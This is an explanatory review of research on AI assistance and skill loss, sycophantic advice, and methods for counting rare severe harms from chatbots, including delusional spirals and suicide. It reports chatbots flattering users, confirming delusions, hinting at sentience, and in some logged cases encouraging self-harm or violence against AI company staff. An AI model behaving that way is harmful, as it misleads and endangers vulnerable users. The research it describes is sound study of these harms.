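GPT Base raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor did not score detectably lower. The experiment covered about 15% of the maths curriculum, so the result is more relevant to schools than one from a single laboratory session.

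AI help may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave both groups three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

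| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group who were weak at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more weak students. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

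The evidence on persistence is weaker. Participants were paid the same no matter how many problems they solved, so a person annoyed at losing the AI had little reason to carry on. The same person might persist at work or in an exam.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The people who asked for hints may have done better because they were already better at fractions or more motivated, rather than because asking for hints protects learning. Such differences presumably explain why the 12% who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the comparison group, even though both had practised in much the same way.

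Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Fan describes a trial of 120 people in which those with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI scored 39% on a quiz two days later, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. The gap was already there at the end of the first session, which suggests that the AI users had learned less rather than forgotten faster.

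### Programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python package with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

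The AI group wasn't detectably faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging (finding and fixing errors). People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, sponsored the research, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain the result.

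This kind of test can easily fail. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25–35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, which would make any harm look smaller. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Doctors

Students and programmers in these trials were mostly learning or practising something. Experts could also lose a skill they already have, but the best-known evidence for this does not come from a randomised trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers measured the share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found at least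 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

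The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of these examinations, less often than they had without any AI a few months earlier, although randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Doctors who had stopped looking carefully might miss growths even with AI, but a change in patients or workload would explain the low figure just as well.

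In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, calls the results of another colonoscopy study reassuring. A better study would introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics first, then compare unaided examinations there with those at clinics that don't have it yet.

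### When people learn as much or more

Some people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without it. They were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later, although this lead narrowly missed statistical significance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules during the second test.

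Students in this experiment earned more for doing well on the tests, and both groups spent about the same time studying. AI could therefore change how they used that time but not lead them to finish early, as it can at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a commercial maths platform. According to Fan, after ChatGPT's release they spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve. Their results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The study is observational, but cheating alone would not easily explain the fall in supervised results.

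Contractor and Reyes estimated an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of the AI systems in this literature were restricted or customised for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. They also found six experiments that randomly varied how people used the same AI tool, for instance by withholding answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of the six, the version that made learners do more of the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

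This is much stronger evidence than comparing people who happened to ask for hints with people who asked for answers, and it shows that the loss is avoidable. But making people do more work isn't always enough. In one trial that Fan describes, students given only questions to reflect on were less likely to revise their work than those given direct suggestions, probably because many beginners didn't know what to do with the questions. In another, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

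A company may still have little reason to offer such a version. Most participants in Liu and colleagues' second experiment wanted answers, and a chatbot that withholds them may get lower ratings. Researchers could offer students both kinds of tutor for a term and record which one they open the night before homework is due.

### Advice and independent judgement

Judgement is harder to test than arithmetic because there is often no agreed right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied it through personal conflicts. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51%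 of the time.

Three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the flattered participants' ratings differed from the others'.

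| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much either way.

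Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the flattering model again. Ratings and return visits would therefore be higher for the model with the worse effect on users, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update.

These experiments had no neutral adviser and no group without advice, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them overconfident. The trial that found flattery may reduce people's satisfaction with their friends did include a neutral chatbot. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the people who saw no need to apologise may have been right.

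Cheng and colleagues measured how one conversation changes one opinion, which doesn't show that people have become worse at judging for themselves. To test for that, researchers could have people discuss their conflicts with a flattering or a neutral chatbot for a month, then judge new disputes without AI. An independent panel would choose the disputes so that the participant's side is at fault in half of them. People whose judgement had suffered would think themselves in the right almost as often when their side was at fault as when it wasn't.

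### Whether a lost skill matters

Many drivers who use satellite navigation can no longer find their way with a map, and few of them mind. If the tool is cheap, reliable and always available, a driver can spend the effort on something else. Losing a skill this way need not be disempowering, and a low score on a test without the AI may reflect a situation that never arises. This is a good reason not to count every drop in unaided performance as harm, but it does not hold in four situations.

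Users may lose access to an AI tool because a company retires the model or goes bankrupt, or because a government intervenes. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the damage seems to have been small. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and few people could have lost much skill by then, so a ban today might have very different effects.

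The price of an AI tool may rise once its users have lost skill. Suppose a translator earns $150 a day on her own and $200 with a tool that costs $10 a day. She would pay up to $50 a day for it. Two years later, her unaided work has got worse and would earn only $120, so she would pay up to $80. If the company raises the price to $70, she will keep paying, although the $130 she has left is $20 less than she earned before she used the tool. A rival selling a similar tool for $10 would protect her from the increase, because her lost skill makes her dependent on AI tools in general and not on one company.

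This example also shows how a deactivation experiment can mislead. Losing the tool harms the translator more after two years than it would have at the start, so the tool looks more valuable, but the whole increase comes from the decline in her own ability. People may also keep relying on an AI tool because each task they hand to it makes unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, which makes handing over the next one more attractive. Liu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

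The tool may make mistakes that the user doesn't notice. Suppose it gets 20 tasks in 1,000 wrong. A skilled user catches 16 of these mistakes and a user who has lost the skill catches 10, so the number missed rises from 4 to 10. If the second user would have made 50 mistakes working alone, she is still better off with the tool. The loss of skill matters more if a single mistake could kill a patient or bring down a bridge.

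Finally, people may need the skill to check the tool's work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, which programmers need when AI-written code goes wrong. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes testing directly whether people can still check AI output after a period of assistance. An investigator could insert known errors into an AI's answers and compare how many are caught by long-term users and by new users.

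Children are a harder case because they may need one skill to learn others. An adult who forgets how to add fractions can use a calculator, but a child who never learns may struggle with algebra. The satellite-navigation argument is also weak for personal judgement, because a chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel, and users often leave out things they know about the other person.

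## Finding and counting rare, severe harm

Families who blame chatbots for suicides have sued, and psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds despite strong evidence against it. It can be a symptom of psychosis, a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

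An ordinary trial won't find severe harm that affects one user in many thousands. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would have a psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and using a chatbot doubles the risk. A year-long trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial with 1,000 users and no cases can only rule out a rate above about 3 in 1,000. Clinical trials of mental-health chatbots are little help either. They usually exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions and test specialised software instead of general assistants, as Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*.

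Investigators therefore have to look for cases that have already happened. Companies' conversation logs cover millions of people but rarely show what happened to them. Reports from patients, doctors and courts include outcomes, but not how many other people used the same product without trouble.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, report the largest published search of conversation logs for this kind of harm. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

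Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. It could also write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower the user. They rated the potential for reality distortion as severe when, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion. They counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

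The researchers sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for disempowerment in each of these from none to severe, then checked the moderate and severe ones for signs of actual disempowerment.

| What the conversation may distort | Severe potential | Actual cases |
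|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 720 contained signs that this had happened, so the distortion occurred in at most about one in ten. Many of the actual cases in the top row may have had only moderate potential, so their ratio to the severe cases, nearly two-thirds, is not the share of severe cases that came true.

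Users usually brought a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it; Claude rarely invented the false belief itself. Claude confirmed the suspicion emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some users came to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, typically writing things like "I should have listened to my own intuition."

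The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. People use Claude a lot for programming, so a companion app could have a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved exactly like Claude.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they had actually adopted a false belief, but not when they had taken an action they regretted. This is probably because people who don't realise they have been misled see no reason to complain. The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to rate them, so they don't show that users would have preferred the misleading reply to a better one.

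Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Training on the reward model's scores would therefore do little to make replies less disempowering, at least on prompts like these.

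In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift toward riskier topics explains only part of this. New models, changes in who uses Claude, and changes in how freely people confide in it may also have contributed.

### How many flags are right

Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual cases, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so. But a classifier can also overcount, especially when harm is rare.

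Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which would be excellent performance. In a million conversations, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,899 flags are right, or 47%. Anyone who reported the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would say 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. If researchers know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the estimate:

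true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, as it should be.

The false-flag rate is hard to estimate precisely, even from a large sample. Suppose people read 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier flags 10 of them. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. In the formula, the lower value gives a true rate of 0.16% and the upper value gives 0.01%, so the answer could be off by a factor of ten.

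Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. With a sample of 400, researchers would find that 47% of the flags are correct, give or take 5 points, so the harm that the classifier catches occurs in 0.08–0.10% of all conversations. They still need to estimate the harm it misses. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about one harmful one, so it is better to read mostly conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, and to give each of them less weight in the estimate because they are oversampled.

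Sharma and colleagues ran much smaller checks. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. For actual disempowerment, they adjusted the classifier's instructions until its labels matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false flags, it would have made many obvious mistakes while they searched for those examples.

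That argument is reasonable evidence against a high false-flag rate, but even a very low rate would matter here. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for 300 of the roughly 720 cases flagged as actual reality distortion. The published interval of 0.045–0.052% accounts only for random sampling error. Screening could also have made the estimate too low, since in a test the small screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. The results support "a few conversations in 10,000" better than 0.048%, and Sharma and colleagues say not to treat their figures as precise.

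### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation doesn't measure how many people are affected. If 1,000 users have 100 conversations each and 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful conversations, which could involve 100 different people or all involve the same person.

Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small share of users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, focusing on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. Most of the about 6,000 heaviest users they examined rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

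The researchers followed these heavy users for up to three months. Emotional use stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives caused these changes. Harm may also be concentrated in a small group, though emotional use isn't itself harm.

Heavy users can also look worse than they are because their conversations are longer. Suppose a classifier checks every message, wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and labels the whole conversation if it flags any. A harmless conversation of 10 messages then has a 1% chance of a false label, and one of 200 messages has an 18% chance. Phang and colleagues warn about this bias, and for the ChatGPT logs they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

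OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column applies those shares to a billion weekly users, about the number ChatGPT has now.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
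| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

These rates are from October 2025 and may be out of date. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new rates in February, and in November Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing the 0.15% figure for suicidal intent.

The first two rows count people in distress, whatever the cause. Platformer compares the numbers with an estimate that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any product with a billion users will have many who are unwell. The product may be helping some of them. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Benefits were common throughout the group, but those with suicidal thoughts in the past year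 reported more reliance on AI and more replies that could have encouraged harm.

A weekly rate is also a poor measure of how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could find the actual share by counting individual users over a year.

False positives are a problem here too, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it doesn't give its classifiers' error rates. If they wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would make up five-sevenths of the 0.07% of users flagged. OpenAI also says signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, so the classifiers may miss people as well.

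OpenAI's figures on how ChatGPT responds are more relevant to harm. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about both suicide and other severe symptoms. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer such replies from GPT-5. They agreed only 71–77% of the time about which replies were acceptable, so part of the remaining failure rate depends on which clinicians OpenAI asks.

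### Reading the conversations of people who became delusional

Another approach is to find people who say they were harmed and read their chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 19 such users, many of whom they found through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. About half of the users believed they had made an impossible scientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel, about half discussed whether the AI was conscious, and one died by suicide.

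A language model labelled each message for 28 features. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages met the researchers' definition of sycophancy, but that definition is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener does. The chatbots did this in 36% of messages.

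Two of the researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). A classifier can be more reliable for one kind of harm than for another, so researchers need to check each kind separately.

When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 10% of the time. They handled violence worse, discouraging it in 17% of cases and encouraging it in 33%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by mistake.) One man thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

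Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This doesn't establish that romance prolonged them, because someone in love with a chatbot is likely to express romantic interest and also to talk to it for longer.

The study is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond terribly to people in danger. It can't show how often this happens among users in general, because everyone in it had already come to harm. It also can't show which chatbot behaviors contribute to harm, since behaviors such as flattery may be just as common with users who come to no harm. Researchers could test this by running the same classifier on the logs of people who used the same models just as heavily and came to no harm.

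### Case reports

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, for people who posted on behalf of an "awakened" AI. She confirmed 115 cases and guessed, with little confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. About 800 million people used ChatGPT at the time, so this would be between 1 user in 400,000 and 1 in 80,000.

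Lopez calls psychosis the exception among these 115 cases. Many of the relationships seemed harmless to her, and she thinks a few may have prevented a suicide. She first wrote that most were clearly parasitic, but softened this after a reader asked for her evidence. She lists traits that seemed to predict involvement, including heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Without similar information about other Reddit users, it is hard to tell which of these are real risk factors.

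Researchers could estimate the total better than by guessing if they compared two lists of cases. Suppose a support group has 100 members with spiral personas, and 10 of them are also among Lopez's 115. If the lists are independent, Lopez has found about a tenth of all cases, so there are about 1,150. But people who post publicly about a persona may also be more likely to join a group, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

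Doctors see more serious cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Doctors probably missed others, since few would have thought to ask about chatbots. Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026) reports on a study at a large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. The headline suggests that people having a first episode may be the most vulnerable, but the 61% figure would support that only if first episodes were less common among the centre's other psychosis patients of the same age.

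Lawsuits are a third source of cases. Two legal organisations filed seven against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. By February 2026, a California court had brought a number of such cases together, and OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file many more. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm because it depends on publicity and on whether lawyers expect to win. But a court can order a company to hand over complete records, so a single lawsuit may eventually be much better documented than any case in a survey.

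### Comparing cases with a background rate

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and a condition strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year. Then 10,000 users will develop the condition each year even if the chatbot has no effect. That is about 27 a day, and those who use the chatbot daily will all have used it within a day of falling ill. Journalists could therefore find many true stories of people falling ill soon after using a harmless product.

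The background rate can also hide real harm. If the product raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 1,000 extra cases a year. Researchers would struggle to detect them because they seldom know the background rate to within 10%, particularly for a group as unusual as a chatbot's users. For example, psychosis often begins in early adulthood, so the background rate among users of a product popular with students will be higher than the national average.

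A case-control study doesn't require knowing the background rate. Researchers find people who have the condition and compare their past behaviour with that of similar people without it. Suppose 60 of 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis had used a chatbot for over an hour a day, compared with 60 of 400 other people of the same age, sex and area. The odds of heavy use are 60 to 140 among the patients and 60 to 340 among the others, a ratio of 2.4. When the condition is rare, heavy users' risk of it is also about 2.4 times everyone else's.

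This method needs only hundreds of people, but it can't rule out reverse causation. Psychosis often develops over months of poor sleep and withdrawal from friends, and a person might well talk to a chatbot more during that time. Researchers should therefore measure use from chat records that predate the first symptoms rather than from what patients remember.

A sudden change in a product can help too. Lopez found almost no spiral personas before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. Mental illness in general doesn't surge within weeks, so the update probably had something to do with it. But the surge is evidence of a change in what people talked about, not necessarily in how many became ill. People's delusions have long featured the technology of their day, which need not have caused the illness. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of a patient's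 delusion about a machine connected to the bed by invisible wires. If GPT-4o made people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, hospital admissions for psychosis should have risen among its users that spring and not among similar people who used other chatbots.

Investigators need to count rare benefits in the same way, including any suicides that a chatbot prevents. If a product prevented 500 suicides a year and caused 400, national statistics would show a small improvement despite the 400 deaths. The company could reduce the harm without losing the benefit if it could find out what went wrong in those cases.

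### Judging a single case

Courts and doctors have to decide about one person, and a background rate can't tell them whether that person would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose a man with no psychiatric history starts talking to a chatbot for eight hours a day in March. In April he announces that he has discovered faster-than-light travel, and in May he is in hospital. Several kinds of evidence would strengthen or weaken the case that the chatbot contributed:

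- **Timing.** His emails from before March may show that he already held strange beliefs or had stopped sleeping.
- **The transcript.** It matters whether he or the chatbot first proposed the discovery, and whether the chatbot answered his doubts with reassurance. If he twice asked whether he was deluded and it twice told him he was a genius, that is strong evidence that it helped to sustain the belief.
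- **Other causes.** Drugs, a bereavement or a family history of psychosis could explain the illness without the chatbot, or could have made him more susceptible to it.
- **Stopping and restarting.** Doctors who investigate side effects of drugs ask whether symptoms fade when the patient stops taking the drug and return when the patient resumes. The same test is possible here, but a man in hospital usually loses his chatbot and starts medication at about the same time, so his recovery fits either explanation. A relapse soon after he resumed the conversations, while still taking his medication, would be more telling.

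An investigator could also feed his messages to the same model many times. If it endorsed the discovery in 95 of 100 attempts, the product's behaviour was predictable. If a rival model questioned the discovery every time, a safer version was evidently feasible. Neither result would show whether a more sceptical reply would have helped him, since he might have ignored it or gone to another chatbot.

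The chatbot could have harmed him without being the only cause. He might have become ill within a few years anyway, but the conversations may have made him ill sooner or stopped him from seeing a doctor in April. How much of that counts as harm depends on the baseline, as it does for any other user.

### What companies report and what outsiders can see

Regulators have begun to require some reporting. From July 2027, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they handle suicidal thoughts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to.

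Neither rule will produce a rate of harm. The number of crisis referrals goes up when more users are in danger, but also when a company gets better at noticing them or shows a helpline number more readily, so a company with a high count may be the safest. The European rule leaves a company to judge whether its own system led to a death. That is hard to establish, and the company has an interest in denying it. Drug regulation handles this better, because manufacturers have to report serious suspected side effects without first deciding that the drug was responsible.

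Similarly, Moore and colleagues recommend that chatbot companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, along with borderline cases in which use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Comparing the borderline cases with the severe ones could reveal what makes a case become severe.

For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on totals that companies choose to publish and chat histories that users donate. A difference between the rates for Claude and ChatGPT might only reflect different definitions. Sharma, Phang and Moore and their colleagues have all published their classifiers' instructions, so a regulator with access to several companies' logs could apply the same definitions to each.

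Companies can miss severe harm too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A company's logs also stop when the user closes the app, so the company may never learn that the user later went to hospital.

Researchers could fill that gap by asking users for permission to link their chat records to their medical records, with an independent body holding both. Suppose a million people agreed, half of them heavy users, and heavy use doubled the risk of a condition that otherwise affects 10 in 100,000 people a year. After one year, the heavy users would have about 100 cases and the others about 50, a difference too large to be explained by chance. As in a case-control study, the chat records would have to show that the heavy use came before the illness.

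Companies are also the only organisations that could run a large enough trial. A university couldn't recruit 235,000 people for each group, but a company with a billion users easily could, and companies already test new features on random samples of users. Withholding a safeguard they knew worked would be unethical, but when they introduce one gradually, they could choose at random who gets it first and compare how many people in each group have a crisis before everyone has it.
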